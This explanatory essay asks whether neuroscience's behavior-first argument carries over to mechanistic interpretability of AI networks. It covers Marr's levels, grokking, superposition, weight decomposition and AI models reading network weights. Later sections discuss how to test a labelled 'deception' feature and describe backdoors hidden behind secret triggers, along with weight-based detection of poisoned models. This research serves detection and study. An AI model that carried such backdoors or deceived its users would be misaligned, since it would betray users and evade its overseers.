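# Differences between brains and artificial networks that bear on the behavior-first argument in AI interpretability

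## The case for studying behavior first, and how it was carried over to AI

Mechanistic interpretability explains the outputs of an artificial neural network by the computations inside it. Neuroscientists have worked for far longer on the matching problem in animals, explaining behavior by what happens among nerve cells, and they disagree about where to begin. Some argue that researchers should usually analyze behavior carefully before they study the circuits that produce it. This behavior-first argument was originally about brain research, but in 2024 one of its advocates helped apply it to AI models.

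Brains and artificial networks are hard to study for some of the same reasons, such as their huge numbers of interacting parts and the lack of agreement on which parts to study. They also differ in four ways that may matter a great deal to the behavior-first argument. Researchers can read every number inside an artificial network. They can alter any part of it exactly and with little effort. They know what its training rewarded, because someone wrote that down. They can also copy the network or train another by the same recipe. Whether these differences weaken the argument depends on which of its premises they affect, so it helps to identify the premises first.

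### How a network completes a sentence

Give a language model the words "The capital of France is" and it will probably output "Paris". Inside, the model turns each word into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of artificial neurons. A typical neuron computes something very simple:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the values that reach the neuron from the previous layer, and f is a fixed function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The w's and b are weights, which training adjusts and which stay the same afterwards. The result, a, is the neuron's activation. Changing the prompt from France to Italy changes the activations but not the weights, and "Rome" then gets the highest score in the final layer.

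A long list of activations means little to a human reader, so researchers look for features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons. For example, one direction might be strongly active whenever the text is about France. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. One circuit might combine "France" with "capital of". Much of this vocabulary goes back to Olah, Cammarata and colleagues. Their *Zoom In* (2020) claimed that people can find meaningful algorithms in the weights by studying the connections between neurons.

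Two kinds of experiment are common in AI interpretability. In an ablation, the researcher removes a component's contribution and sees what changes. In activation patching, she runs the model on a prompt asking for the capital of Italy, saves one activation, and inserts it into a run on a prompt asking for the capital of France. If the output changes from "Paris" to "Rome", that activation carried the information about the country.

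The same example illustrates what neuroscientists call Marr's levels, which David Marr proposed for the study of vision. The first level is what problem a system solves and why. Here, the problem is to supply the missing part of a fact. The second level is the algorithm. A system could look up the answer in a stored list of countries and capitals, or it could gather everything associated with France and everything that is a capital, then pick what the two groups have in common. The third level is the physical parts that carry out the algorithm, in this case layers and neurons. Marr thought it was much easier to find an algorithm by analyzing the problem than to infer it from the hardware, and he compared studying perception only through neurons to studying flight only through feathers.

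### The argument of 2017

Marr's point is central to *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, the 2017 *Neuron* paper by Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues that gave the behavior-first argument its current form. By then, neuroscientists had new tools such as optogenetics, which switches chosen neurons on or off with light, and methods for mapping a connectome, the full diagram of which neurons connect to which. The paper argues that researchers had begun to choose their questions to suit these tools, and that behavior had become a hasty add-on in papers about circuits. It does not number its premises, but the case rests on five.

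1. Nobody knows in advance which level of brain organization matters for a given behavior.
2. Neural activity and behavior map many-to-many.
3. Interventions show which parts are necessary or sufficient for a behavior. They do not show the algorithm.
4. Parts form a mechanism only in relation to what the whole does.
5. The behavior under study must be natural to the animal.

The first premise is that researchers must choose what to record. A brain has synapses, neurons, ensembles of neurons, regions and rhythms, and recording from one of these means guessing that it is the right one to study. Krakauer and colleagues see little gain in moving from single neurons to ensembles, as a 2015 review had urged, without a theory linking ensembles to behavior. Nervous tissue can also do more than an animal ever uses, so a pattern in the recordings may have nothing to do with the animal's behavior. Their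 best illustration is flocking. Simulations reproduce a flock from a few simple rules, one of which is that each bird steers toward the average heading of its neighbors, and no dissection of a bird would have suggested that rule. Their usual example from real nervous systems is the roundworm, whose behavior biologists still cannot fully explain despite having had its connectome for decades.

Many-to-many mapping means that different circuits can produce the same behavior, and one circuit can take part in several behaviors. The first of these is called degeneracy, or multiple realizability in philosophy. Barn owls and gerbils, for instance, locate sounds by different algorithms. Motor learning is a richer example. When experimenters disturb people's reaching movements, people gradually correct the error, and Marr at first believed that the circuitry of the cerebellum would reveal how. Later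 behavioral experiments showed that learning from error, learning from reward, and deliberate strategy combine to produce what looks like one smooth correction. How much each contributes depends on the experimenter's instructions and feedback. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that if a behavior has many possible neural bases, any one circuit is at best an instance and doesn't reveal a general design principle.

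The paper's sharpest criticism of intervention studies concerns their language. Neuroscientists who have shown that silencing circuit X abolishes behavior Y tend to add that X "underlies", "mediates" or "is involved in" Y, but these verbs only restate the experimental result. A better standard of explanation would be whether one could now write the rules for a robot or computer to do the same thing. The paper's example is Parkinson's disease. Patients move slowly because they have lost dopamine, but that does not explain why less dopamine should slow movement. Behavioral experiments suggested that patients weigh effort against accuracy differently and have lost some of their implicit motivation to move fast. Only then did experimenters design matching tasks for mice, find cells in the striatum (a region deep in the brain) whose activity tracks the vigor of movement, and show that suppressing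 those cells reduces it. The mouse experiments relied on intervention, but their interpretation came from the human behavior. The paper also supports its argument with a study in which neuroscientific methods, including lesions, failed to recover the known design of a microprocessor.

The fourth premise is philosophical. It uses the philosopher William Bechtel's definition of a mechanism as "a structure performing a function in virtue of its component parts", their operations and their organization. Without the function, there is no way to say which parts belong to the mechanism or what they contribute. Parts can also lack abilities that the whole has. Heart cells beat, for example, but their ion channels do not. Researchers who forget this credit parts with abilities that only whole animals have, a mistake the paper attributes to some work on mirror neurons.

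Krakauer and colleagues argue that researchers have to find out what counts as behavior by studying how an animal lives in its own habitat. They regard a coordinated response to an arbitrary laboratory stimulus as merely a stimulus response, which may recruit neural activity that plays no part in natural behavior. Research on weakly electric fish illustrates the problem. These fish sense objects in the dark through distortions in an electric field that they generate. For years experimenters applied distortions across the whole fish, which the fish treat as signals from other fish, whereas prey disturb only a small patch of the field. After researchers had tracked prey capture in three dimensions and computed what the fish sense, they began to apply small local distortions and found a filtering system in the hindbrain that handles the two kinds of signal differently. Krakauer and colleagues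 also acknowledge a mild counterexample. The best-understood behavior of these fish, a shift in frequency that keeps two neighbors from jamming each other, may have entered the literature as a mere stimulus response.

### Three conclusions of different strength

These premises might establish three different conclusions, which are easy to confuse. The strongest is that behavior must always come first, and a single case in which someone understood a circuit before the behavior would refute it. Krakauer and colleagues make the weaker claim that in most cases the study of neural implementation goes best after behavioral work, and that behavioral research is "for the most part, epistemologically prior" where the goal is to explain a behavior. They exempt some work, such as the biophysics of receptors, and call for a pluralism in which behavioral work provides understanding and interventions test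 causes. The weakest conclusion is that findings at each of Marr's levels constrain what can be true at the others, which doesn't require any order. Krakauer and colleagues sometimes shift between the three. They describe a loop in which behavioral and neural work inform each other, but in the paper's last sentence they state without qualification that nobody can properly characterize the neural basis of a behavior without first studying the behavior independently.

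The premises support the middle claim unevenly. Degeneracy and the limits of interventions show that circuit work is not enough by itself, but not that it should come second, because an insufficient method can still be a sensible place to start. The case for studying behavior first rests on the other three premises, which imply that a researcher needs some idea of what the whole system does, and in what circumstances, before she can pick out the relevant parts. They don't settle how detailed that idea must be. Bechtel's definition requires only a description of the function, which might be quick and rough, while the paper calls for behavioral work as fine-grained as the neural work. It supports this stronger demand with four case histories (Parkinson's disease, sound localization, electric fish and motor learning), all chosen because behavioral analysis succeeded. A claim about most cases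 would need a count that also includes the times behavioral analysis failed and the times researchers succeeded by starting from the circuit.

### From brains to language models

Psychologists' old objections to behaviorism might suggest that AI researchers should turn from outputs to internal representations. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) want internal explanations too. David Poeppel is an author of both this paper and the 2017 one, and both make much the same criticism. Here it is that interpretability researchers too often treat finding a component that affects the output as if it were an explanation. The 2024 paper cites work on language models that located the layers carrying a fact, but editing those layers did not change the fact as expected. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues suggest that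 researchers may have misjudged what the layers do because nobody had spelled out the steps by which the model reaches its answer.

Their remedy is a four-level version of Marr's scheme, which they apply to the recall of facts. The top level is a formal statement of the problem. A fact is a triple F = (S, R, A) of subject, relation and attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris), and belongs to a domain D, such as political geography. The input is an incomplete triple (S, R, ⊥), where ⊥ marks the gap, and the output must be a completion that lies in D. Stating the problem this way lets researchers check whether a network of the given architecture could solve it at all, a step they would otherwise skip.

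The next step is to propose a candidate algorithm. It raises the scores of all attributes associated with the subject, does the same for the relation and for the two together, combines the three sets of scores, and outputs the attribute with the highest total. For example, "France" would raise the scores of Paris, wine and the euro, while "capital" would raise those of Paris, Rome and Tokyo, so only Paris would gain from both. The level below the algorithm describes basic operations that could carry it out, in this case a key-value memory, in which one vector, the key, responds to a pattern in the input, and a partner vector, the value, adds the associated information. The bottom level identifies parts of the network that could implement such a memory. Candidates include the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. This hypothesis predicts that some vectors in the first weight matrix of an MLP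 layer respond strongly to the subject, and that their partners in the second matrix promote attributes related to it.

Vilas and colleagues also distinguish a behavior from the capacity behind it, which the 2017 paper leaves mostly implicit. A model that sorts pictures of cats and dogs from pictures of objects may have an abstract notion of an animal, or it may rely on backgrounds that accompanied animals in its training images. The outputs look alike until someone tests the model on inputs for which the two explanations predict different results. This is a reason to study behavior carefully in AI research that doesn't depend on any claim about brains. But Vilas and colleagues also accept that one cannot determine the algorithm from the capacity alone, since several algorithms may realize it. Degeneracy therefore counts as much against relying only on behavior as against relying only on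 circuits.

The paper argues that researchers who hope to work upward from a network's smallest parts without prior theory still rely on theory when they choose which components to examine and which inputs to vary. These choices can mislead them if left unexamined. For example, many assumed that single neurons would be the meaningful units, until other work suggested that networks represent features as directions in activation space. The paper also questions whether success on small networks will carry over to large ones. It cites the Human Connectome Project as a warning from neuroscience about wiring diagrams that did not produce explanations.

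Still, they call for top-down and bottom-up work at the same time, which is not quite behavior first. They judge that advocates of both directions in neuroscience have overpromised, including Krakauer's side and opponents such as György Buzsáki, who would start from the brain's own activity. Their worked example supports combining the two more strongly than they say. The formal definition organizes the example, but researchers had found much of its content by looking inside networks. The algorithm for recalling facts comes from a study of language models' internals by Chughtai and colleagues, and the evidence for key-value memories also came from inspecting trained networks. Their recommendation amounts to mutual constraint, which is the weakest of the three conclusions and much easier to defend than the others.

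Vilas and colleagues acknowledge that the brain is an opaque biological substrate and the artificial network a more accessible virtual one, then say that the obstacles to explanation will naturally be similar. The second claim does not follow from the first. If an obstacle exists because brains are hard to access, better access should remove it. They also note that animal learning and evolution have no easy counterparts in artificial systems, but leave the consequences of this difference to future work.

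### Olah's list of advantages

Three years earlier, Chris Olah, a leading figure in mechanistic interpretability and later a co-founder of Anthropic, had emphasized this same difference in access. His short note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) begins with a disclaimer that he knows little about neuroscience, then lists six reasons his job is easier than a neuroscientist's.

- Researchers can record the response of every neuron to as many inputs as they like, without noise or fatigue, and go back to the same neurons later.
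- They have the weights as well as the connectome, so they know whether each connection excites or inhibits, and how strongly.
- Many artificial neurons share the same weights, which shrinks the number of distinct ones. Olah counts about 1,000 neurons for early vision in InceptionV1, an image classifier, against about 150 million in the corresponding first visual area of the human brain.
- They can start from random noise and optimize an input until it strongly activates a chosen neuron. Whatever appears in the resulting image is there because it made the neuron respond.
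- They can ablate neurons, force them to chosen values, or edit individual connections. One group had removed trees and windows from generated images this way, and another had made a game-playing agent blind to one type of enemy while sparing its other skills.
- Everyone can study the same network. A neuron that detects cars in InceptionV1 is available to any laboratory, whereas a neuroscientist soon loses access to the cell she has described.

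As a bonus he adds that the work raises fewer moral worries than experiments on animals, at least for now.

Olah's list dates from a time when researchers mostly studied image classifiers. Weight sharing reduces the number of distinct weights to study, but this helps less with language models that have hundreds of billions of parameters. Olah also does not mention the training objective or the possibility of retraining a network from scratch to see what changes, though both may bear on the behavior-first argument more directly than some of the items he includes. Nearly everything on the list makes measurement or manipulation easier, except optimized inputs, which Olah offers as a remedy for a deeper problem. Researchers do not know the range of functions a neuron might perform, so they cannot just test a few hypotheses against each other. An image optimized from noise can suggest a hypothesis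 they had not considered, but it is also very unlike a natural stimulus, and Krakauer and colleagues warn against such stimuli.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah illustrates the gap between access and understanding by comparing a network's parameters to a compiled program, which contains machine instructions without the programmer's readable code. Anyone can print the whole file, but reverse engineering it is still hard, and engineers usually start with some idea of what the program is for.

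In 2026 Olah made his case to neuroscientists in a keynote at Cosyne, a large computational neuroscience conference, speaking by video link to an audience in Lisbon. He asked the organizers not to post the recording, so the available account is an attendee's blog post, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), written partly from notes. According to the post, Olah said that language models are easier to study than brains, that people who cannot understand language models will probably not understand brains, and that AI research needs neuroscientists' help. The reception was cool, and an openly hostile question drew applause. The attendee thought Olah was right on the technical points but felt that he had misjudged an audience that wants to understand animals. The post records no exchange about whether behavior should come first.

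### Which premises would survive perfect access

Suppose neuroscientists could record all of a brain, change any part of it, and restart it from the same state, which is everything on Olah's list. Some of the five premises would then be much weaker, and others would be unaffected.

The premise about interventions is the most open to challenge when the argument is applied to artificial networks. A lesion experiment shows only whether the behavior survives or suffers. Someone who has a network's weights and can set every component to any value can also tabulate what each component computes from its inputs. A single ablation still doesn't reveal an algorithm, but better experiments are now available. Perfect access also creates a problem for the standard of understanding that Krakauer and colleagues proposed, which is whether one could instruct a computer to perform the activity. An artificial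 network's weights are already such instructions, and anyone can run them without understanding anything. The standard therefore has to require rules that a person can follow, which access alone does not supply.

The premise about levels has a practical part and a principled part. The practical part is that neuroscientists must decide where to put their electrodes before they know what matters. Complete recordings would ease that pressure, since a wrong guess would matter little. The principled part is that complete records contain endless patterns, unsorted by importance. Krakauer and colleagues expressly deny that more data would help. They maintain that even a full map of a microprocessor's activity through an entire game would give no insight without a hypothesis about the game. Recent neuroscience fits that view but cannot prove it, because recordings are still far from complete. Ba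 (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, reports great advances over a decade in recording from brains, but finds that a theory linking computation to intelligent behavior "remains elusive". In AI, the shift from neurons to directions as the unit of analysis supports both sides, because researchers with full access picked the wrong unit at first but corrected the mistake by studying networks from the inside.

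No instrument can remove degeneracy, because it is a property of the systems themselves. How much it matters depends on what the researcher wants to learn. Krakauer and colleagues want general principles of how brains produce behavior, and one circuit in one animal is weak evidence for those. A developer who wants to know, before releasing a model, how it arrives at its answers doesn't need a general principle. With full access, she can examine the mechanism that model uses, even if many others could have produced the same outputs.

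Parts form a mechanism only relative to what the whole does. This is a point about the concept of explanation, so it would hold even for an observer who knew everything. For a brain, the description of the whole has to come from behavior or from guesses about evolution. An artificial network also has a training objective, but "predict the next word" is far too coarse to reveal that a model recalls capital cities, let alone how. Researchers also can't yet derive the finer structure from the way a network was trained. In *Interpretability*, Batson (2026) likens trained networks to biological systems full of accidents of their history, and acknowledges that the field lacks a strong theory of how data, model and optimization produce what researchers find inside.

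Of the argument's premises, the demand for natural behavior changes most in the move to AI. In animals, the demand rests on evolution, because selection shaped the nervous system for some tasks and not others. A language model has no native habitat in that sense. The text it was trained on might stand in for one, or the uses people put it to. Vilas and colleagues choose people's uses when they ask that explanations cover the varied prompts of real users as well as those of controlled experiments. The two can differ, since people may use a model for tasks its training data hardly covered. Choosing between them is not a matter of access to the model's internals, and even complete knowledge of the weights would not settle which one a researcher ought to study.

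## Complete access to weights and activations

### What the worm's wiring diagram leaves out

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and since 1986 biologists have had a map of nearly all the connections among them. They also know its genome and its cell types. Krakauer and colleagues cite the worm as a warning. If all this knowledge still explains so little of what the worm does, starting from circuits looks like a poor way to understand anything larger.

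But biologists never had full knowledge of the worm. The map does not by itself show whether one neuron excites or inhibits another, or how strongly. It also misses signals that travel outside the wiring. Neurons release neuropeptides, small molecules that spread through the tissue and act on any cell with the right receptor, including cells that share no synapse with the sender.

Randi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Signal Propagation Atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how much these omissions matter. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time, recorded how the others responded, and tabulated the sign, strength and timing of the influence for more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. The results often differed from predictions based on the anatomy. Some signals disappeared in worms with a mutation that impairs neuropeptide release, so part of the difference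 came from signaling outside the synapses. The atlas also predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than models based on the wiring did.

*Connectome-Constrained Networks Predict Neural Activity Across the Fly Visual System* (Lappalainen et al., 2024) describes an artificial network with the wiring of 64 cell types from the fruit fly's motion pathways. The connectome does not include the properties of individual neurons and synapses, so the researchers left these as free parameters and trained the network to detect motion. The trained network's predictions agreed with recordings from 26 earlier studies. The wiring became predictive once the researchers added a task, and they knew which task to use because neuroscientists had long linked these pathways to motion vision. This supports a modest form of the behavior-first argument, because "detect motion" is a one-line description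 of a function, much less detailed than the behavioral work Krakauer and colleagues want.

Researchers are still producing larger connectomes. In September 2026, TLDR (2026), a technology newsletter, described a new map for fruit-fly research as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. The worm's map already included every neuron, so its size was not the problem.

An artificial network has none of these gaps, because its weights give the strength and sign of every connection and no signals pass between its neurons outside those connections. Research on the worm shows that wiring alone does not explain behavior. Artificial networks are a better test of whether complete internal knowledge would also fail to explain it, because nobody has ever had that knowledge of a worm.

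### Addition on a dial

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Olah wrote that "in principle we have everything we need" to reason through an artificial network, and that anyone willing to look can read algorithms directly off the weights. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) describes a well-known case that supports his view. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. Given two numbers a and b from 0 to 112, the network must output the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. For example, 100 and 20 give 7.

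A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too large. The network works more like a dial with 113 marks. It converts each number into an angle, and adding two numbers then means adding two angles. Running past a full turn does no harm, which is what modular addition requires. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. Writing w for 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency, it can combine the two inputs through a standard identity:

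cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

A matching identity gives the sine. The output weights then compare the combined angle with the angle of every possible answer c, again by multiplying cosines and sines. The score for c comes out as approximately a sum, over a handful of frequencies k, of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This sum is largest when c is the correct remainder. Each term is a cosine, which never exceeds 1 and equals 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns, meaning that k(a + b − c) is a multiple of 113. Since 113 is prime and k lies between 1 and 112, that happens only if a + b − c is a multiple of 113. The correct remainder is the only c from 0 to 112 that satisfies this condition, so every term equals 1 there and is below 1 at any other c, whichever frequencies the network uses.

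A single frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gives 14 × 8 = 112, just short of a full turn, and scores 0.998 against 1 for the right answer. Adding k = 35 raises the right answer's score to 2 and lowers the wrong one's to about 0.01, because 35 × 8 = 280 is close to two and a half turns, where the cosine is nearly −1. Further frequencies lower the scores of other near misses in the same way.

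Nanda and colleagues found this structure in the weights. The matrix that turns each number into a list of activations consists almost entirely of sine and cosine waves at a few frequencies, and the same waves appear in the weights that lead to the output.

The researchers had chosen the task, so they knew from the start what function the network computed, and they needed that knowledge to read the weights. The waves are visible only when the rows of the matrix are in numerical order, so someone given the same weights with the 113 symbols shuffled would not see them. But studying the network's answers more closely would not have revealed the algorithm, because a network that added correctly by carrying would give the same answers. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) remark in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers understood the network's strategy only in retrospect.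 The case therefore supports the idea that researchers must know roughly what a system does before they can explain its parts, but it counts against requiring behavioral work to be as detailed as the internal work. However, this is one small network with an unusually well-defined task, and other networks may learn a different algorithm for the same addition.

### Knowing every part

Most of what a language model does has no one-line definition, and researchers with complete access have so far explained much less of it than of the behavior that does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat this as normal for the field. In Marr's terms, researchers know essentially everything about a network's physical level. Yet, they write, "we understand each individual part; however, we do not understand the system". They compare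 researchers to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will.

On this view, researchers lack a shorter description that predicts what the network will do. The variables in such a description, called features, are usually neither neurons nor weights. Researchers have to posit them and then look for evidence, as physicists did with subatomic particles. A short description isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that this work depends on the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms behind a network's ability to generalize. They call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

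So far this agrees with Krakauer and colleagues, who deny that more data would produce understanding. But access does let researchers test what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness, which means that an explanation's intermediate steps match the model's activations, layer by layer. Behavioral faithfulness requires only that the explanation give the same outputs as the model. If two researchers disagree about whether the addition network carries or rotates, their explanations predict identical outputs, so they have to check the activations to settle the disagreement. Neuroscientists can rarely run this check because they cannot record every intermediate step. Access therefore largely removes the problem of degeneracy for a particular network, though researchers still have to think of the algorithm to test.

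### Three features in two neurons

Thinking of candidates is harder because the obvious units are often the wrong ones. Many neuroscientists long regarded the single neuron as the basic functional unit of the nervous system, and early interpretability researchers followed them. Sharkey and colleagues describe how this idea failed for both brains and artificial networks, because single neurons in both turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several kinds of feature. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, are also polysemantic, and whole layers are too coarse.

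A leading explanation for artificial networks is superposition. A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. Suppose a layer has only two neurons and must represent whether a text concerns France, football or cooking. It could place the three directions 120 degrees apart:

- France: (1, 0)
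- football: (−0.5, 0.87)
- cooking: (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer can check for a feature by multiplying the two activations by that feature's two numbers and adding the results. A text about France alone produces the activations (1, 0), so the check gives 1 for France and −0.5 for each of the others. Replacing negative numbers with zero leaves only France. If the text is about French football, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and both features are still detectable at half strength. If all three topics occur together, they cancel to (0, 0), and the layer can't detect any of them. Superposition works well only when few of the features are present at once, as is usual for topics, since most texts cover only a few.

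A researcher who watched only the first of these neurons would see its activation rise for France and fall for both football and cooking, so no single label would describe it. Real layers have thousands of neurons, and the number of directions that barely overlap grows much faster than the number of neurons. A complete recording contains the meaningful variables but does not identify them, so the behavior-first premise about levels holds even with full access.

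Some researchers try to train networks in which the problem is less severe. t3n's *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box* describes a "weight-sparse" transformer, an experimental language model built to be easier to understand than the usual densely connected models. Leo Gao of OpenAI estimated that it was at most as capable as GPT-1, a model from 2018. A model this limited helps researchers study how models work in general, but it does not explain the models that people use.

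### Mirror neurons and "deception" features

After researchers find a direction in a network's activations, they still have to work out what it represents. Neuroscientists have long had this kind of dispute about mirror neurons, which were first found in the premotor cortex of monkeys and fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual do the same. Many researchers inferred that these cells let the monkey understand the other's intention. They reasoned that the cells represent the intention when the monkey acts, so if the same cells fire when it watches, it must have understood the intention. Krakauer and colleagues object that "an interpretation is being mistaken for a result", because nobody had shown by an independent behavioral test that the monkeys understood anything.

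Labels for features in language models can lead to the same mistake. A direction might be active when a model follows an instruction to write falsehoods, and also when it reads about swindlers. If researchers call this a "deception" feature, readers will assume that the model is deceiving someone whenever the direction is active. But the direction might instead represent lying as a topic, or fiction, or any conflict with the preceding text. Deception is something a whole system does to someone else, so showing it requires evidence that the model has the true answer available and gives a false one where that would mislead. For example, researchers could ask the model the same question with and without a reason to mislead, and check that it answers correctly when it has no such reason.

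These are behavioral experiments, so the mirror-neuron objection carries over to AI. But a researcher may find the direction before running the experiments, as long as she doesn't label it until afterwards. She can also search millions of texts for whatever activates the direction most strongly and see whether the results fit the label, which was never possible with monkeys. The search matters because a wrong label can pass casual checks. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A feature that responded to those fingers would look like a fish detector on most photographs of a catch.

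### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

Most of this work looks for features in activations, which are the results of a computation, but another line of research looks at the weights that carry it out. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms directly into the weights, it is natural to search for them there. The first attempts, beginning with *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), dealt mainly with toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the compute this approach needs by splitting each weight matrix into very simple pieces. By April 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues) had applied a version of the approach to a whole small language model.

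Their method writes a weight matrix W as a sum of pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one pattern in the incoming activations and adds one pattern to the outgoing ones. An optimization procedure adjusts the pieces until any given input needs only a few of them. The remaining pieces must be removable in any combination without changing the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues explain this last condition with a fake decomposition that has a separate piece for each training text, designed only to reproduce the model's output on that text. It would match the model perfectly on those texts but reveal nothing about how the model works. The condition rules out such lookup tables.

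The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 pieces available, the decomposition used about 10,000, and on average only 205 mattered at any one position in a text. Many had roles a person could describe. For example, one pair jointly detected "it" followed by a form of "to be". Such roles were often spread over several attention heads, so a researcher studying one head at a time would have missed them.

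The pieces reproduce the model only partially. With all of them switched on, the decomposed model predicts text as well as the original did after 82% of its training computation. With only the pieces that count as important for each input, the figure falls to between 8% and 12%. Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal would do the most damage. Removing the combinations found by a short search changed the output moderately, and removing those found by a longer search changed it drastically. They say they have not yet explained the full computation, because they traced how pieces influence one another but not how the neurons' nonlinear functions transform the signals. Their automated labeling also made mistakes, such as missing that two pieces tend to activate immediately after the first token (roughly, the first word) of a text,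 whatever the text is about.

Even so, the result is evidence against the strongest behavior-first claim, because Bushnaq and colleagues found describable parts without first analyzing any particular behavior. The method still depended on behavior, since a piece counts as important only if the model's output on some text depends on it. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a variant in which the researcher selects a set of texts, which amounts to selecting a behavior. The method then recovers only the mechanisms that process those texts, which takes much less computation. If full decomposition continues to require too much computation for large models, researchers may choose the behavior first for that reason alone.

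### AI agents as readers of weights

An AI model may be able to interpret millions of weights that people cannot. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and collaborators at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell from a small network's weights alone which game it had learned to play. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) lists a more surprising result, in which Astra was given only the middle layers of three small language models and, in all six attempts, identified both the training language and exactly which attention heads copy earlier text.

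*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the game result within weeks. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 trials, and fell to chance when the weights were shuffled. The models did much worse on three new games that Goworek and colleagues designed. Astra recovered where objects appear on the board, which a simple heatmap of the input weights also shows, but mostly missed how the games work, such as which action does what.

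Their most informative experiment used a network that plays the video game Breakout, whose weights Astra had chosen directly rather than by training. Two AI models each translated the network into ordinary code without running it, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The models succeeded even when they were told nothing about the game. This is a clear case of understanding a system from its internals without first studying its behavior. But the network was in effect a compiled program. Only 4% of its weights were nonzero, whereas ordinary training makes nearly all weights nonzero. The models had complete access to both written and trained networks, so access cannot explain why the written one was so much easier to understand. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh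 and colleagues (2026) found that agents could rebuild hand-written networks for 13 algorithmic tasks from descriptions of at most 200 words, with no loss of accuracy. That comes close to the standard of understanding that Krakauer and colleagues proposed, but these networks were also designed to be readable.

AI models that read the weights of trained networks seem to fill gaps with prior knowledge. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of ten kinds of image, the model correctly identified two groups of outputs, vehicles and animals. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, the model still found the two groups, but every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong because it had relied on the usual order. It also called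 one output "frog" although the feature favoring that output responded most to trees. These errors show that a plausible label can come from the model's memory rather than from the weights it is reading, but most of the tests were single runs on one model, so they don't establish how often such errors occur.

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model to read weights. They first asked it to predict the output of tiny transformers with about 2,000 parameters. It learned to multiply activations by weights but could not chain these operations together on its own. When ordinary code handled the steps in between, it reached 99% accuracy on networks it had never seen. They conclude that "the bottleneck is not access to weights but algorithmic composition".

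Kabra and colleagues also give what may be the best practical reason to start from internals. A model can contain a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input includes a secret trigger. Earlier work showed how to build backdoors that no efficient method of testing can set off, which leaves no behavior to analyze. Their weight reader had seen no backdoors in training, yet it detected 94% of the models with a standard backdoor. It also flagged 20% of the clean models, and it was less reliable when the backdoor bypassed the attention pathway. Goworek and colleagues report a similar pattern without special training. In 10 of 10 runs, Astra picked out a small language model that had been poisoned during training, but it never found the trigger or described what the poisoned model would do. Researchers can evidently use weights to detect that something is wrong before anyone has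 seen the behavior, but so far they have not been able to identify the behavior this way.

All of these networks are tiny by current standards. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* notes that even the largest models in the MIT experiments were thousands of times smaller than Astra, and that a comprehensive understanding of frontier models is still far off.

### Who can look inside

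Developers control complete access to the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so only their staff and any outsiders they admit can examine them. Everyone else can only send and receive text. Developers of open-weight models such as Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen publish their weights, so anyone with enough computing power can study every number in them. Olah's point that all laboratories can examine the same network applies only to open-weight models.

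Goworek and colleagues ran into this limit when they tried to find out whether Astra's new abilities came from a new base model or from further training of an old one. An employee of the developer could have looked up the answer, but the researchers could not inspect Astra. Instead, they sent the same twelve short texts to it and to two earlier OpenAI models and compared the token counts. The counts matched, which suggests but does not prove that all three models share a base model.

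Outside researchers therefore have to start with behavior when they study closed models, whatever the merits of the behavior-first argument. If a developer reports that it has found a deception feature in its model, or that it has found none, outsiders cannot repeat the internal analysis. They can only test whether the model's behavior fits the claim.

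## Exact and cheap interventions

A researcher who can read every weight and activation in a network still has to find out which of them matter for a particular answer, usually by changing something and seeing how the output changes. Neuroscientists do the same with animals. The third premise of the behavior-first argument is that such experiments show which parts a behavior depends on but not how those parts produce it. This may be because the tools of neuroscience are crude, in which case the exact tools available for artificial networks should help. Or it may be because controlling a system isn't enough to understand it, however good the tools are.

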